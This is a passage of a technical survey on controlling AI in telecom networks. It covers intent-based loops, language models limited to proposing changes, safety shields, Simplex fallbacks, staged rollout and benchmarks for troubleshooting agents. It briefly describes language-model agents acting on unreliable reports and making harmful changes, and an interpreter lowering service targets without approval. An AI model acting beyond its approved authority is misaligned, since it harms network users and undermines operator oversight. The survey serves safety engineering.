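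One remedy is to use a cautious estimate when there is little data. For 19 successes in 20, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is about 0.75, which puts Proposal 2's expected total at 12.5. If the estimate for Proposal 1 rests on 950 successes in 1,000, its lower end is about 0.935 and its expected total is still below 10, so the evaluator makes the right choice. Engineers should also compare predictions with outcomes over time, but this is slow because it takes roughly 250 comparable placements to distinguish a success rate of 0.80 from one of 0.85 with reasonable confidence. Outcomes are also available only for the proposals the system chose.

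Ericsson's next version of the loop uses a similar calculation. *Creating autonomous networks with intent-based closed loops* (Niemöller, Szabó and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which each intent has a penalty for failing to meet it, and an evaluator adds up the penalties. In one example, the penalty is 10 for a video service and 1 for a low-latency service. When the low-latency service starts, it takes capacity from the video users, whose quality falls below target, so the total penalty is 10. A proposer suggests giving video traffic a higher priority. A predictor applies expert-written rules that link priority to bandwidth and bandwidth to video quality, and finds that the low-latency service would then lose too many packets. The evaluator approves the change because the total penalty would fall from 10 to 1.

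The prediction in this example is a single outcome without a probability, so the evaluator treats an uncertain improvement as if it were certain. The approval rule is also lenient, because it passes any action that is not expected to raise the total penalty, including changes that improve nothing. Since any change to a live network could disrupt it, an operator would do better to require some minimum gain.

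The 2022 design handles time more carefully. Its agents can wait for an earlier change to take effect, which prevents the loop from correcting the same fault twice. If the evaluator rejects a proposal, it can send the proposer the reason, and after several failed attempts the system reports that it cannot fulfil the intent.

### What to learn and what to write down

Builders can use either a learned model or a rule for most roles in the cognitive layer, so they need a basis for choosing. Niemöller and Mokrushin (2018), in *Cognitive technologies and automation*, argue that learned models do best on narrow tasks with a lot of data. One of their examples is an Ericsson model that predicts user satisfaction. It was trained on network measurements paired with survey answers, because the relationship between the two would be hard to write down by hand.

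Explicit reasoning works better for drawing conclusions across several areas. If the knowledge base contains the rules that a satisfaction score below 5 is low and that low satisfaction makes customers leave, the software can conclude that a user with a score of 4 is about to leave, and it can trace that conclusion back to the score. The example, also theirs, shows a weakness of such rules too. The rule treats leaving as certain, although many dissatisfied customers stay.

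Learned models and knowledge bases also differ in how easily they can be extended. To extend a learned model from radio faults to billing, for instance, engineers need training examples that combine both kinds of data, and then have to retrain and redeploy the model. Engineers can extend a knowledge base by adding facts and rules, but somebody has to keep the larger collection consistent, and drawing conclusions from it takes longer. Niemöller and Mokrushin therefore recommend using learned models as specialists and connecting their findings through explicit reasoning.

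This is still a sensible default for numerical predictions, but it is a less complete guide now that language models can interpret requests and documents from many areas without training on each combination. Two designs from 2026 use language models this way but give them different amounts of authority.

### A language model above a learned controller

*From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) describes an Ericsson system with an interpreter, an optimiser and a controller. The paper applies it to link adaptation, in which a base station decides how densely to pack the data in each transmission and how much error protection to add. Dense packing can deliver more data, but more transmissions fail and have to be repeated, while cautious settings are reliable but slow. The base station has less than a millisecond to choose, so the system's language model cannot be involved in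 each choice.

The interpreter consists of two small language models. The first translates an intent into a template of objectives and constraints, and the second steps in when the network keeps missing a target. The optimiser turns the template into a weight that sets how strongly the controller should favour delivering more data over saving radio capacity. It updates the weight once a second by trying a value, measuring the result and estimating which value to try next. The controller then picks the settings for each transmission. It has learned the whole range of trade-offs through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, so the optimiser can change its behaviour without retraining it. Almost every transmission succeeds when the weight is near 0, and about 60% fail when it is near 1. Throughput is highest at about 0.34.

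Written rules allow the second language model only to recommend raising a target, lowering it or leaving it alone, and require it to justify the recommendation with figures from the measurements. Ordinary code decides the size of the change. In the experiment, an alert started when a speed target had been missed in more than 55% of the last 12 readings. The code could then move the target by at most 0.08 Mbps at a time and 0.40 Mbps in total, and never below 5 Mbps or above 9 Mbps. A single bad recommendation could therefore do little harm. But this total resets with each alert, so a series of alerts could lower a 7 Mbps target to 5 Mbps without anyone's approval. The limits also apply only to the target. A safety shield, covered in the next section, checks a learned controller's individual actions.

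Before extra training, the interpreter's first language model always produced a template in the right format, but only 11.3% of the templates were entirely correct. Training on example intents raised that share to 98%.

Demirel and colleagues tested the system in a detailed simulator of a 5G network with several cells. In one test, the intent was to maximise total throughput while guaranteeing 99.99% reliability for one group of users. Reliability was above 99.99% for 94% of the two-minute simulation. They compared the system with two baselines: the standard 5G method, which adjusts its settings to hold the error rate at a fixed target, and reinforcement-learning controllers trained separately for throughput and for reliability. The new system had a lower error rate than either baseline for the traffic with the reliability guarantee, and about the same throughput as the controller trained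 for throughput.

This result is useful mainly because one controller served both groups, and a base station has no time to switch between models for each user. The lower error rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the standard method was set to target 1% errors on the reliable traffic, not to get as close to zero as possible. Meeting a guarantee for 94% of two minutes also leaves the customer below the promised level for about seven seconds.

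Another test used the whole system, including the second language model. The intent was to maximise the cell's throughput and give streaming users an average of at least 7 Mbps "whenever possible". Some users' signals were too weak to reach 7 Mbps, and the system wasted capacity trying to serve them at that rate. When the interpreter began to lower the target halfway through the test, the cell's throughput improved by 4.79%.

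That gain came from lowering the target for the users with the worst signal, which the words "whenever possible" allowed. If 7 Mbps had been a contractual minimum, this would have been a breach. The gain was measured against a version of the system that kept the target fixed. The design can also replace the second language model with rules that recommend a direction from thresholds on the same measurements. The reported comparison does not include this rule-based version, so it is unclear whether the language model improved on it.

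### Letting a language model propose but not execute

Zhang and colleagues set stricter limits on what can put a change into effect. In their reference architecture, published in August 2026, a language model can interpret a request, gather logs and configuration data, and draft a change, but it cannot approve the change or apply it to the network.

Conventional software first checks that the draft has the right format, complies with the policies and stays within the requester's permissions. It can also check conditions that must always hold, such as a hospital remaining reachable, and test the change in a simulator or a network digital twin. If the draft fails, it goes back to the language model with the reasons. If it passes, an operator or an established authorisation process decides whether it can proceed. Existing controllers then apply the approved change, in stages where appropriate,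 and monitoring can trigger a rollback.

Both 2026 designs keep the language model out of decisions that must be made in milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues leave those to conventional controllers, optimisers or compact learned models whose timing and stability engineers can bound. The designs differ on slower decisions. In Ericsson's system, a lower speed target takes effect as soon as the code has limited its size, whereas the stricter architecture would require authorisation first.

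Ericsson's white paper on agents calls an agent restricted while people set the bounds on its goals, and unrestricted once it can lift those bounds. An interpreter that moves the target between 5 and 9 Mbps is restricted if the operator's goal was anywhere in that range. If the goal was 7 Mbps, the interpreter is changing it. The operator has to decide which goal it meant before turning the system on.

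The main reason to separate proposals from execution is that nobody can yet guarantee that a language model's output is correct. In the same white paper, Ericsson lists the usual safeguards, such as filters and restrictions on the output's grammar, and acknowledges that they do not ensure correctness. Checks outside the model work regardless of who or what made the proposal, so they can also catch an engineer's mistakes.

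Zhang and colleagues did not build or test their architecture, so the evidence for it comes from the systems they review. The strongest example is Confucius, which uses language models to turn operators' requests into sequences of existing procedures. It had been in production for two years with more than 60 applications, and it verifies a procedure before any step that could change the network. Most systems in which a language model sets the objectives for a controller, as in Ericsson's design, are still benchmarks or research prototypes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support giving language-model agents direct, end-to-end authority over live networks. That seems right, although Confucius shows only that separation can work, not that a system with more authority would have failed.

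Separation also has drawbacks. If every adjustment at the railway station waits for approval, the evening peak may be over before the change takes effect. The checks also catch only the problems that somebody anticipated. A draft can comply with every policy and still send traffic to a cell that is due to close for maintenance in ten minutes, if no rule covers maintenance. A range approved in advance, like the one in Ericsson's system, is probably better for small, frequent and easily reversed changes, while the delay is worth accepting for rare changes that affect many users.

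### Unforeseen cases, stale knowledge and model drift

Whichever design an operator chooses, a case will eventually arise that the people who wrote its rules did not foresee. In the video service example, the experts assumed that more bandwidth improves video quality. Suppose the real problem is an overloaded video server. Raising the priority would take capacity from the low-latency service without helping the video users, and the total penalty would rise to 11 instead of falling to 1. The loop would measure the failure in its next cycle, but the rule would produce the same prediction again unless an engineer corrected it. A learned predictor could avoid the mistake only if its training data included overloaded servers and some measurement that revealed them.

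Stale knowledge affects both rules and models. Zhang and colleagues point out that operators build their view of the network from systems that record data under different timestamps and names, and that a record may be valid only for a certain period or area. Suppose the knowledge base lists free servers in the nearby data centre, but the record is 20 minutes old and another service has since taken them. Proposal 1 would pass every check and then fail. Testing it on a digital twin would not help if the twin used the same record. The system should store the time and scope of each fact, recheck the important facts just before acting, and drop the proposal if they have changed. Engineers can test this by replaying past incidents with some of the data missing or out of date.

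Model drift is a loss of accuracy caused by changes in the network after a model was trained. According to Zhang and colleagues, learned controllers can perform well on a fixed network layout and then degrade when traffic shifts or the operator installs new hardware. Drift is hard to notice from the output alone. For example, the proposer in the placement experiment learned from loads that engineers generated in a test environment. If customers began to use the service differently, the proposer would still return complete templates that looked as good as before.

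Varied training data can delay the problem. Demirel and colleagues trained their controller on simulated cells with radii from 166 to 1,200 metres, several bandwidths and users moving at up to 30 metres per second. But every simulation used the 3.5 GHz band, so an operator using another band would need new tests.

Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal drift once it has started. If a predictor gives each placement a 0.95 probability of meeting its target and only 85 of the next 100 do, the shortfall is very unlikely to be due to chance. A result of 92 would not be alarming by itself.

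If the model keeps training on new data, as the predictor in the cognitive layer does, the model in use is no longer the one that engineers tested. An update can also improve one KPI while breaking a constraint that was absent from training. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the earlier tests after each update, checking that the system still blocks unsafe proposals, and reducing its autonomy until the new version has passed. They apply this to changes in prompts, policies and templates as well as to retrained models.

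As another safeguard, Ericsson's 2026 system falls back on rules alone when conditions differ too much from those in training. None of the reported experiments tested this fallback. An operator should test it on recent traffic before relying on it, because a network change large enough to make the model unreliable may also have made the rules out of date.

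## Limiting and testing a learned controller before it acts alone

A rule-based fallback takes over only after conditions have moved outside those a learned controller was trained on. Engineers can also limit what the controller learns and check each action before it reaches the network. Much of the early telecoms work on such limits dealt with antenna tilt, which can cut people off when it is set wrongly.

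### Why trial and error is risky on a live network

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more. To find better actions, it must also explore by trying some whose results it cannot yet predict.

Operators can tilt many antennas remotely. Tilting an antenna further down strengthens the signal near the site, raises capacity there and reduces interference with other cells, but users at the edge of the cell may lose coverage. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020) simulated an urban network of 21 cells and 2,000 users. Early in training, an unrestricted learned controller gave much worse coverage than the rule-based algorithm already in use. The controller improved later, but in a real city its early attempts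 would have left people without a signal.

*Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020), another paper from Ericsson, reports that the risk of degraded service had kept reinforcement learning out of live tilt control. Its method trains the controller on records of a trusted algorithm's past decisions rather than on the live network. These records contain little about the tilts that the algorithm avoided, so the controller can probably learn to depart only modestly from the algorithm's choices.

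A controller has more freedom when it trains in a simulator, but it still has to adapt to the real network afterwards. Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025) warn in *SafeSlice* that it can make thousands of poor decisions while adapting. Engineers could not review all these decisions by hand. In *AI for zero touch systems with a focus on trustworthiness*, Vulgarakis Feljan (2020) gives about 2,000 parameters for a 5G site and 510 sites for a mid-size city, or roughly a million settings.

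### Constraints during training

The simplest limit is a penalty in the reward, which lowers the controller's score whenever coverage falls too far. A large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh it, as with the weights discussed earlier. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the limit separate from the reward. The controller maximises its expected reward while keeping an expected cost, such as the shortfall in coverage, below a set limit. A common method, named after the mathematician Lagrange, maximises

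reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and raises the multiplier λ for as long as the cost exceeds the limit. Training therefore finds the size of the penalty, and engineers don't have to guess it.

Such a limit often applies to an average. For example, if coverage had to average at least 95% over ten hours, a controller could meet the limit with nine hours at 97% and one hour at 77%, leaving nearly a quarter of the area without coverage for that hour.

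Nagib and colleagues tested both kinds of training limit in a simulation of network slicing, which divides one physical network into several virtual ones. The controller shared a base station's capacity among video, voice and virtual-reality gaming. Gaming had a delay limit of 10 milliseconds, lowered to 5 in some tests. With only a penalty in its reward, the controller exceeded the limit on average delay in all four kinds of test. A controller with a Lagrangian constraint did well when conditions resembled its training, but poorly when the traffic or the limit changed.

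Training constraints make a controller less likely to propose bad actions, which leaves less for later checks to catch, but they cannot stop a particular action. SafeSlice, proposed by Nagib and colleagues, therefore adds a separate model that predicts the delay each action would cause. If the predicted delay exceeds the limit, the software substitutes the most similar division of capacity whose predicted delay is acceptable. In the most favourable comparison, this cut breaches of the limit by 93.24%. SafeSlice used more capacity than the controller with only a penalty.

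### How a safety shield works

SafeSlice's check is a simple form of safety shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) set out the general method, in which software builds the shield from explicit rules and an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. The shield doesn't need access to the learned controller's internals, so engineers can replace the controller and keep the shield.

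Ericsson Research applied the method to antenna tilt. Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues presented a short version in *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (2021) and gave the details later that year in *Safe RAN control*. An engineer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Always, coverage is at least 95%" forbids any dip below that level. "Always, eventually, coverage is at least 95%" permits dips if coverage recovers after each one, but sets no deadline for recovery.

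The shield then works as follows.

1. Software translates the rule into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks whether a sequence of events satisfies the rule.
2. The learned controller practises in a simulator. From the records, the software builds a Markov decision process, the same kind of model that the cognitive layer's predictor used. To keep the model small, it includes only the measures that the rule mentions and groups their values into bands.
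3. The software combines the model with the automaton and searches for sequences of actions that break the rule.
4. Each time the controller chooses an action, the shield blocks it if it has a 10% probability of leading to such a sequence.

If every possible sequence breaks the rule, the engineer has to relax it. In the 2021 system, engineers did this by trial and error.

Nikou and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated network of 21 cells. Under one rule, the share of safe states rose from 76% to 81.6%. In another count, unsafe states fell 36%, from 994 to 639, but many remained. A threshold below 10% would block more unsafe actions, but also more harmless ones.

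The paper also reports a 68.5% higher total reward with the shield. That figure is hard to interpret because the published reward formula can never give a positive number, yet both totals are positive. An improvement is still plausible, since the reward and the rule both favoured good coverage and quality.

Nikou and colleagues describe one of the rules as preventing signal clarity, coverage and quality from degrading together, but their formula requires all three to be good all the time. A state is therefore unsafe under the formula if any one of them is poor, whereas the description implies that all three must be. This rule produced the figure of 81.6%, so a reader who relies on the description would think the remaining states are much worse than they may be. An operator could catch such mismatches by showing the engineer a few example states and asking which ones the rule should forbid.

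### A tilt change worked through

Suppose coverage must never fall below 95%, and the learned controller outputs a command to tilt an antenna down to gain capacity. The shield's model can be wrong by up to 2 percentage points in either direction (all figures are illustrative).

| Change | Predicted coverage | Lowest possible true coverage | If the shield demands a predicted 95% | If the shield demands a predicted 97% |
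|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 degree down | 97% | 95% | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 degrees down | 96% | 94% | Allowed | Blocked |

A shield that compares the prediction directly with the rule allows the 2-degree change, because 96% is above 95%. But the prediction can be off by 2 percentage points, so true coverage could be 94%. To enforce the rule, the shield has to add a margin equal to the largest possible error, which means requiring a predicted 97%. The prediction of 96% may well be right, and then the shield blocks a safe change and the operator loses some capacity. A more accurate model would need a smaller margin.

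Engineers often know a model's typical error but not its largest one. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, true coverage will be below 95% about one time in six when the model predicts 97%. The shield would have to require a prediction of almost 99% to reduce this to one time in 40. The true risk may be higher because the controller, like the evaluator in the placement example, will tend to pick options that the model overestimates.

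SafeSlice's delay predictor had a typical error of 4.42 milliseconds on a range from 0 to 50, which is large given that the strictest limit was 5 milliseconds. A margin that large would have blocked almost everything. Nagib and colleagues report that the system still performed nearly as well as a version with a perfect predictor, so the errors near the limit were probably smaller. They also found more breaches after tightening the limit, and suggest that the predictor's error was one reason.

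### What a shield guarantees

With a classical shield, a network that starts in a safe state never reaches a forbidden one, provided every action passes through the shield. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this guarantee holds only within the assumed model. The model's assumptions could fail in several ways at an antenna.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
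|---|---|
| The model includes every result an action can have | A new building blocks part of the signal |
| The measurements are accurate and recent | The coverage figures come only from phones that are still connected |
| A safe action is always available | A neighbouring site loses power, and no tilt can restore 95% |
| The formula means what people intended | The engineer wrote "eventually" instead of "always" |
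| Nothing else changes the outcome | Another controller tilts a neighbouring antenna, a problem for the next section |

The bands in Ericsson's model also restrict which limits the shield can enforce. If one band spans coverage from 94% to 96%, the shield cannot enforce a limit of 95%, because it treats all values in that band the same.

A classical shield blocks any action that has any probability of leading to a forbidden state. In a radio network that could be most actions, so practical shields tolerate some risk. But limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Ten successive tilt changes, each with an independent 9% risk, would all pass a 10% threshold, yet the chance of at least one breach would be 61%. Heck and colleagues show that, for this reason, a widely used type of shield that judges each action's risk separately does not guarantee any overall level of safety.

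They also prove that, once a rule tolerates some risk, no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe controller alone. To adapt their example to the antenna, suppose that busy and quiet evenings are equally likely, that a certain tilt always breaks the coverage rule, and that the operator accepts a 50% chance of a breach (an unrealistic figure, to keep the sum simple). A controller that uses this tilt only on busy evenings stays within the limit, and so does one that uses it only on quiet evenings. A shield that allows the tilt on both kinds of evening is unsafe, because a controller could then break the rule every evening. A shield that forbids it on either kind obstructs at least one of these safe controllers.

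Heck and colleagues offer a partial solution, a shield that takes past actions into account. It starts cautiously and allows more as it accumulates records, while its guarantee continues to hold within the model. It may need a very large number of records to become permissive. For a rule about emergency calls, an operator would probably do better to use a classical shield, despite its caution, and keep risk-tolerant shields for goals such as download speed.

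### A shield on real radio equipment

SafeSlice and the 2021 tilt shield ran only in simulation. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a shield on an indoor 5G network with commercial radios and 14 smartphones, where capacity had to be divided among three slices every half second. They had first converted a learned controller into short formulas that engineers can read, but the conversion made it less accurate.

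Their shield has two stages. Fixed rules first correct any action that breaks a known limit, such as handing out more capacity than the cell has. A small learned model then estimates the risk that the action will miss a speed or delay target. If the risk is too high, the shield replaces the action with an earlier decision that worked in the most similar recorded situation.

| Version | Speed target missed | Delay target missed | Reward, relative to the original |
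|---|---|---|---|
| Original learned controller | 7.4% | 1.5% | 1.00 |
| Formulas, no shield | 17.6% | 15.8% | 0.62 |
| Formulas, fixed rules only | 6.8% | 10.7% | 0.75 |
| Formulas, earlier decisions only | 12.0% | 5.9% | 0.76 |
| Formulas, both stages | 3.6% | 0.6% | 0.78 |

Much of the fall from 17.6% to 3.6% comes from repairing damage that the conversion to formulas had caused. Compared with the original controller, the complete system missed roughly half as many speed targets but earned 22% less reward. That may be a reasonable exchange for an operator that pays penalties for missed targets. The two stages also caught different problems, which suggests that written rules and learned risk estimates work better together than either does alone.

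Lu and colleagues do not describe a limit on how much the "most similar" recorded situation may differ from the current one. On an unusual day, the closest record could be a poor match, and its decision could be a bad one to reuse. An operator copying the design should set a maximum difference and hand control to a trusted fallback or a person when no record falls within it.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

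The Simplex arrangement provides such a fallback. It combines an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple trusted controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives an example from aviation, where a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground takes over with a preset roll and pull-up.

For antenna tilt, the trusted controller could be the operator's existing rule-based algorithm. Aumayr and colleagues built a related system, in which the learned controller counts as safe if it performs at least as well as that algorithm. In one version, a model predicts the result of each controller's proposal and the shield picks the better one. In another, the trusted algorithm makes almost all decisions at first, and its share falls while rewards hold steady or improve. Both versions avoided most of the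 early loss of coverage. But in the second version the algorithm's share never rises again, so a learned controller that deteriorates later keeps its share of the decisions. Aumayr and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs an existing safe algorithm, which a new kind of service may not have.

A Simplex system has to switch to its trusted controller while that controller can still prevent a breach. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. Suppose, for illustration, that coverage can fall by at most 0.4 points a minute, that a new measurement arrives every three minutes, and that the trusted controller needs two minutes to stop the decline. Coverage could fall by 2 points over those five minutes, so the decision module has to switch at 97% to keep coverage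 from falling below 95%.

With a measurement only every 15 minutes, the possible fall would be 6.8 points and the switch would have to happen at 101.8%, which is impossible. At that interval, the arrangement can protect the limit only if measurements arrive faster or the advanced controller makes smaller changes. The decision module also needs a higher threshold for handing control back, perhaps 98%. Otherwise, the two controllers could take turns every few minutes.

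Engineers disagree about how much to prove about the trusted controller. The 2021 introduction to runtime assurance describes one school that thoroughly verifies the trusted controller, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the trusted controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use checks during operation instead of proving the controller safe in advance. They prove that their design is safe and apply it to F-16 aircraft and groups of robots, using controllers that sometimes issue unsafe commands. These checks would suit a network's rule-based algorithms, which engineers trust from experience and have seldom proved safe, but the checks require a way to predict what the network will do.

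Safe switching depends on how well engineers know which states are recoverable, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains. Those states are harder to identify for a network than for an aircraft, whose motion follows known equations. If engineers count too many states as recoverable, the trusted controller may take over too late, and if they count too few, the advanced controller rarely acts.

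### Learning where the safe settings are

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, use measurements to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. Engineers first draw a graph of which settings and measurements affect which others. Software uses the graph and past data to find a small group of settings that are probably safe. It then tries new settings near the edge of that group, choosing those that should reveal the most for the effort of testing them, and enlarges the group as results arrive.

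In a simple simulation, the method needed about 6 unsafe trials to map the safe settings, while two methods for constrained reinforcement learning needed more than 60,000 each. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the other two were designed to minimise resource use, not to map the safe settings. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that learning without knowledge of the network's structure requires many more unsafe trials. At about 15 seconds per trial, 60,000 trials on real equipment would take about 250 hours.

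Hammar and colleagues also ran their method on a 5G testbed with simulated radio links. One task, similar to the overloaded railway station, was to find how large a difference in load should trigger moving a phone to the neighbouring cell. The trials they show all stayed within the safe range. However, they had already varied that threshold across its whole range during a week of preparatory measurements. On a live network, those measurements would have carried much of the risk the method is supposed to avoid.

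These experiments counted a setting as safe if it met the requirements with a probability of at least 80%, so a "safe" setting could still fail one time in five. The confidence level for the software's map was 80% in the simulation and 70% on the testbed. An operator can require higher percentages, but the safe group would then be smaller and take longer to map. When the simulated load changed over time, the method made about 20 unsafe trials and found a much smaller safe group.

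### Testing in order of increasing exposure

In an Open RAN network, which lets operators add control software from different suppliers, some of these limits apply before release and others during operation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) places formal verification in the slower of two control platforms, and shields and fallback controllers in the faster one. The learned controller still needs testing with either kind of limit. A sensible approach is to test it first without affecting any users, then gradually expose more users to it. The conditions below are illustrative.

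| Step | Who could be affected | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration verification | Nobody | No proposed setting breaks a written rule |
| Network digital twin | Nobody | Predicted coverage is at least 97% in 500 replayed evenings |
| Shadow running | Nobody | Four weeks without a proposal that engineers would call dangerous |
| Release to a few sites | Users of 10 cells | Two weeks with results no worse than in comparable cells |
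| Wider release | Users of 100 cells, then 1,000, then all | The same result at each stage |

Configuration verification checks a proposed change without simulating traffic. For a tilt change, software can confirm that the cell exists, the new angle is within the antenna's range and no rule protects the site. For a router change, it can calculate whether every permitted connection would still have a path. These checks are quick and exact, so they should run first, but they can't predict how many phones will lose their signal.

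A network digital twin, a model of the live network that software keeps up to date, can make that prediction. Engineers can use it to replay past evenings, add a failed site, or try an antenna tilt that they would never risk in a city. Its results depend on which effects it includes. In the simulator that Aumayr and colleagues used, tilt had no influence on the capacity measure, so a controller trained there could not learn that tilting an antenna down can increase capacity, which is one of the main reasons for doing it.

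*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* distinguishes what a digital twin predicts from whether the system should allow the action. Suppose the twin correctly forecasts that a 1-degree change will leave coverage at 97% and raise capacity. The system should probably go ahead on an ordinary evening, but it should refuse if the neighbouring site is about to close for maintenance, the operator has frozen all changes for an election night, or the requester has no authority over that cell. The forecast could be the same in all four cases, so a separate component has to check whether the rules, the requester's authority and current conditions permit the change, ideally just before it takes effect.

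In shadow running, the controller receives live data and makes decisions, but they are not carried out. Engineers can see how often the shield would have intervened and where the controller disagrees with the existing algorithm. When the two agree, engineers can also compare the controller's predictions with what happened. They cannot see the results of proposals that differ from the existing algorithm's choices. If the controller proposes every hour to tilt an antenna down one degree and the antenna never moves, it may be repeating the proposal only because the first one was never carried out. Engineers cannot tell whether it would have stopped after the first step.

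A short shadow run can also miss unusual conditions. A four-week trial has a 57% chance of missing an event that occurs on 2% of days. Engineers can test the controller on some of these conditions by replaying records of storms, large concerts and equipment failures.

A small release is the first test of the effects of the controller's own actions. The operator should start with sites where neighbouring cells overlap, so that users have another signal if coverage shrinks. It should also keep the old algorithm on similar cells for comparison, because traffic changes from week to week. If coverage falls by half a point in both groups, the new controller is probably not the cause. The comparison cells should not be next to the test cells, since tilting an antenna changes interference in neighbouring cells.

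A trial at ten sites can reveal common problems but will probably miss rare ones. If a fault affects one site in 100, a trial at ten randomly chosen sites will miss it about 90% of the time, and a trial at 100 will miss it about 37% of the time. This is a good reason to widen the release in stages and to keep monitoring the controller after the early stages go well.

Rollback triggers should be in place before the first live change. Typical triggers are coverage below the limit, a rise in dropped calls, an unusual number of blocked actions, and missing measurements. The last is easy to forget because a site that has stopped reporting can look like one without problems.

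A sensitive rollback trigger causes false alarms. If 1% of 15-minute readings fall below the limit by chance, a trigger that acts on one low reading would undo a sound change about once a day at each cell. Requiring two low readings in a row would reduce that to about once in 100 days if the dips are independent, but would delay a justified rollback by 15 minutes. One solution is to require two readings for a small dip and roll back immediately for a severe dip.

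The rollback needs testing too. Restoring the old tilt does not restore the old situation if phones have moved to other cells or a neighbouring site has since failed. For changes that could cut the management connection, the equipment should return to its old configuration by itself unless the controller confirms the new one within a few minutes. (A later section describes what happened when tests and rollbacks failed in practice.)

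### Benchmarks for language-model agents

Language-model agents that diagnose faults or draft configurations need the same staged tests. Benchmarks can show beforehand which agents are worth testing. NetConfEval, an early benchmark, tests a model on configuration tasks that it must answer in a single attempt, without a running network. *Towards a Playground to Democratize Experimentation and Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2025) argues that this is not enough for troubleshooting, where an agent has to probe the network, read the result and decide what to try next.

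*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025) presents NIKA, a public benchmark that runs on emulated networks. It contains hundreds of incidents covering 54 kinds of problem in five scenarios, from data centres to internet providers. Larger models were better at detecting faults, but they still struggled to locate them and identify their causes. That may be good enough for an agent that only raises alarms, but an agent that can also make changes might correctly detect poor coverage and then tilt the wrong antenna.

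Those results date from 2025, and newer models may well do better. They also cover fewer than 20 incidents per kind of problem on average, so a good overall score can hide a serious weakness in one area. An operator should check the results for the faults that are most common in its own network and for those that would do the most damage.

*FaulT-Bench* (2026) accounts for the fact that people often describe faults badly. Each of its 200 scenarios, spread over eight network layouts, starts with a user's report that may be unreliable. For example, a customer might complain of poor coverage when the real problem is a damaged phone. An agent that believes the complaint could change a working antenna and make service worse for everyone else. According to the paper, agents must be able to handle such reports before they can be of much value in live operations.

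Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a harmful repair, so operators need to count harmful actions separately from successes. Suppose one agent repairs 90% of faults and makes 5% worse, while another repairs 80%, makes 0.5% worse and hands the rest to an engineer. The second agent is probably the better choice for acting alone, though the first might still be useful as an adviser.

Even a perfect safety record on a benchmark of this size would leave considerable doubt. If an agent took no harmful action in 200 independent scenarios, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Indosat's operations centre handles 126,000 anomalies a month, so an agent that acted on every one could take almost 1,900 harmful actions a month at that rate.

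## Running several control loops on one network

A controller that passes every test on its own can still do harm once it shares a network with others. For example, an energy-saving loop might lower a cell's transmit power because few people are using the cell, while a coverage loop raises it because some of those people have a weak signal. This can happen even when both loops work as designed and the operator's written intents are compatible, since "save energy at quiet times" and "keep signals strong" don't specify what the power should be at any given moment.

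### Separate applications on the same base stations

Open RAN makes such encounters likely. Its specifications, from an industry body called the O-RAN Alliance, move control software out of the base station and onto two platforms called RAN Intelligent Controllers. The near-real-time platform runs applications called xApps, whose loops take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The other platform runs rApps, whose loops take longer than a second. An operator can buy an energy saver from one supplier and a load balancer from another, and neither supplier needs to see the other's code. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski write that such applications can lack "behavioural interoperability", meaning they may exchange messages correctly through standard interfaces and still make incompatible decisions.

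The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two applications set the same parameter | An energy saver asks for 1 decibel (dB) less power on a cell and a coverage application asks for 1 dB more |
| Indirect | They set different parameters, but one change affects the other's KPI through a known link | A coverage application tilts an antenna, and handovers start to fail in an area that a handover application manages |
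| Implicit | The link exists, but nobody has recorded it | An energy saver and a load balancer together leave many of the users they move with weak signals and failed handovers |

*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026), the source of the last two examples, criticizes the official definitions for not clearly separating indirect from implicit conflicts. The difference depends mostly on what engineers already know. Once they work out why the handovers fail and record the link, software can watch for that conflict as an indirect one. Software can find a direct conflict by comparing commands before anything changes. To find an indirect conflict, it also needs a map of which settings affect which KPIs. An implicit conflict usually appears only in measurements, after some users have had worse service.

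### What the experiments measured

*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) reports early measurements of the damage. The experiments used Colosseum, a large radio emulator, to run one base station with six users in a radio environment modelled on part of Rome. A throughput xApp and an energy-saving xApp both decided how many of the cell's 50 blocks of radio capacity to give to mobile broadband. Alone, the throughput xApp delivered a median of about 4 Mbps, and the energy-saving xApp kept the allocation to about 5 blocks. When both ran, the allocation fluctuated, throughput fell by about half, and the cell used more capacity than it did under the energy-saving xApp alone. Even two xApps with similar allocations reduced broadband users' throughput by 16.4% when run together.

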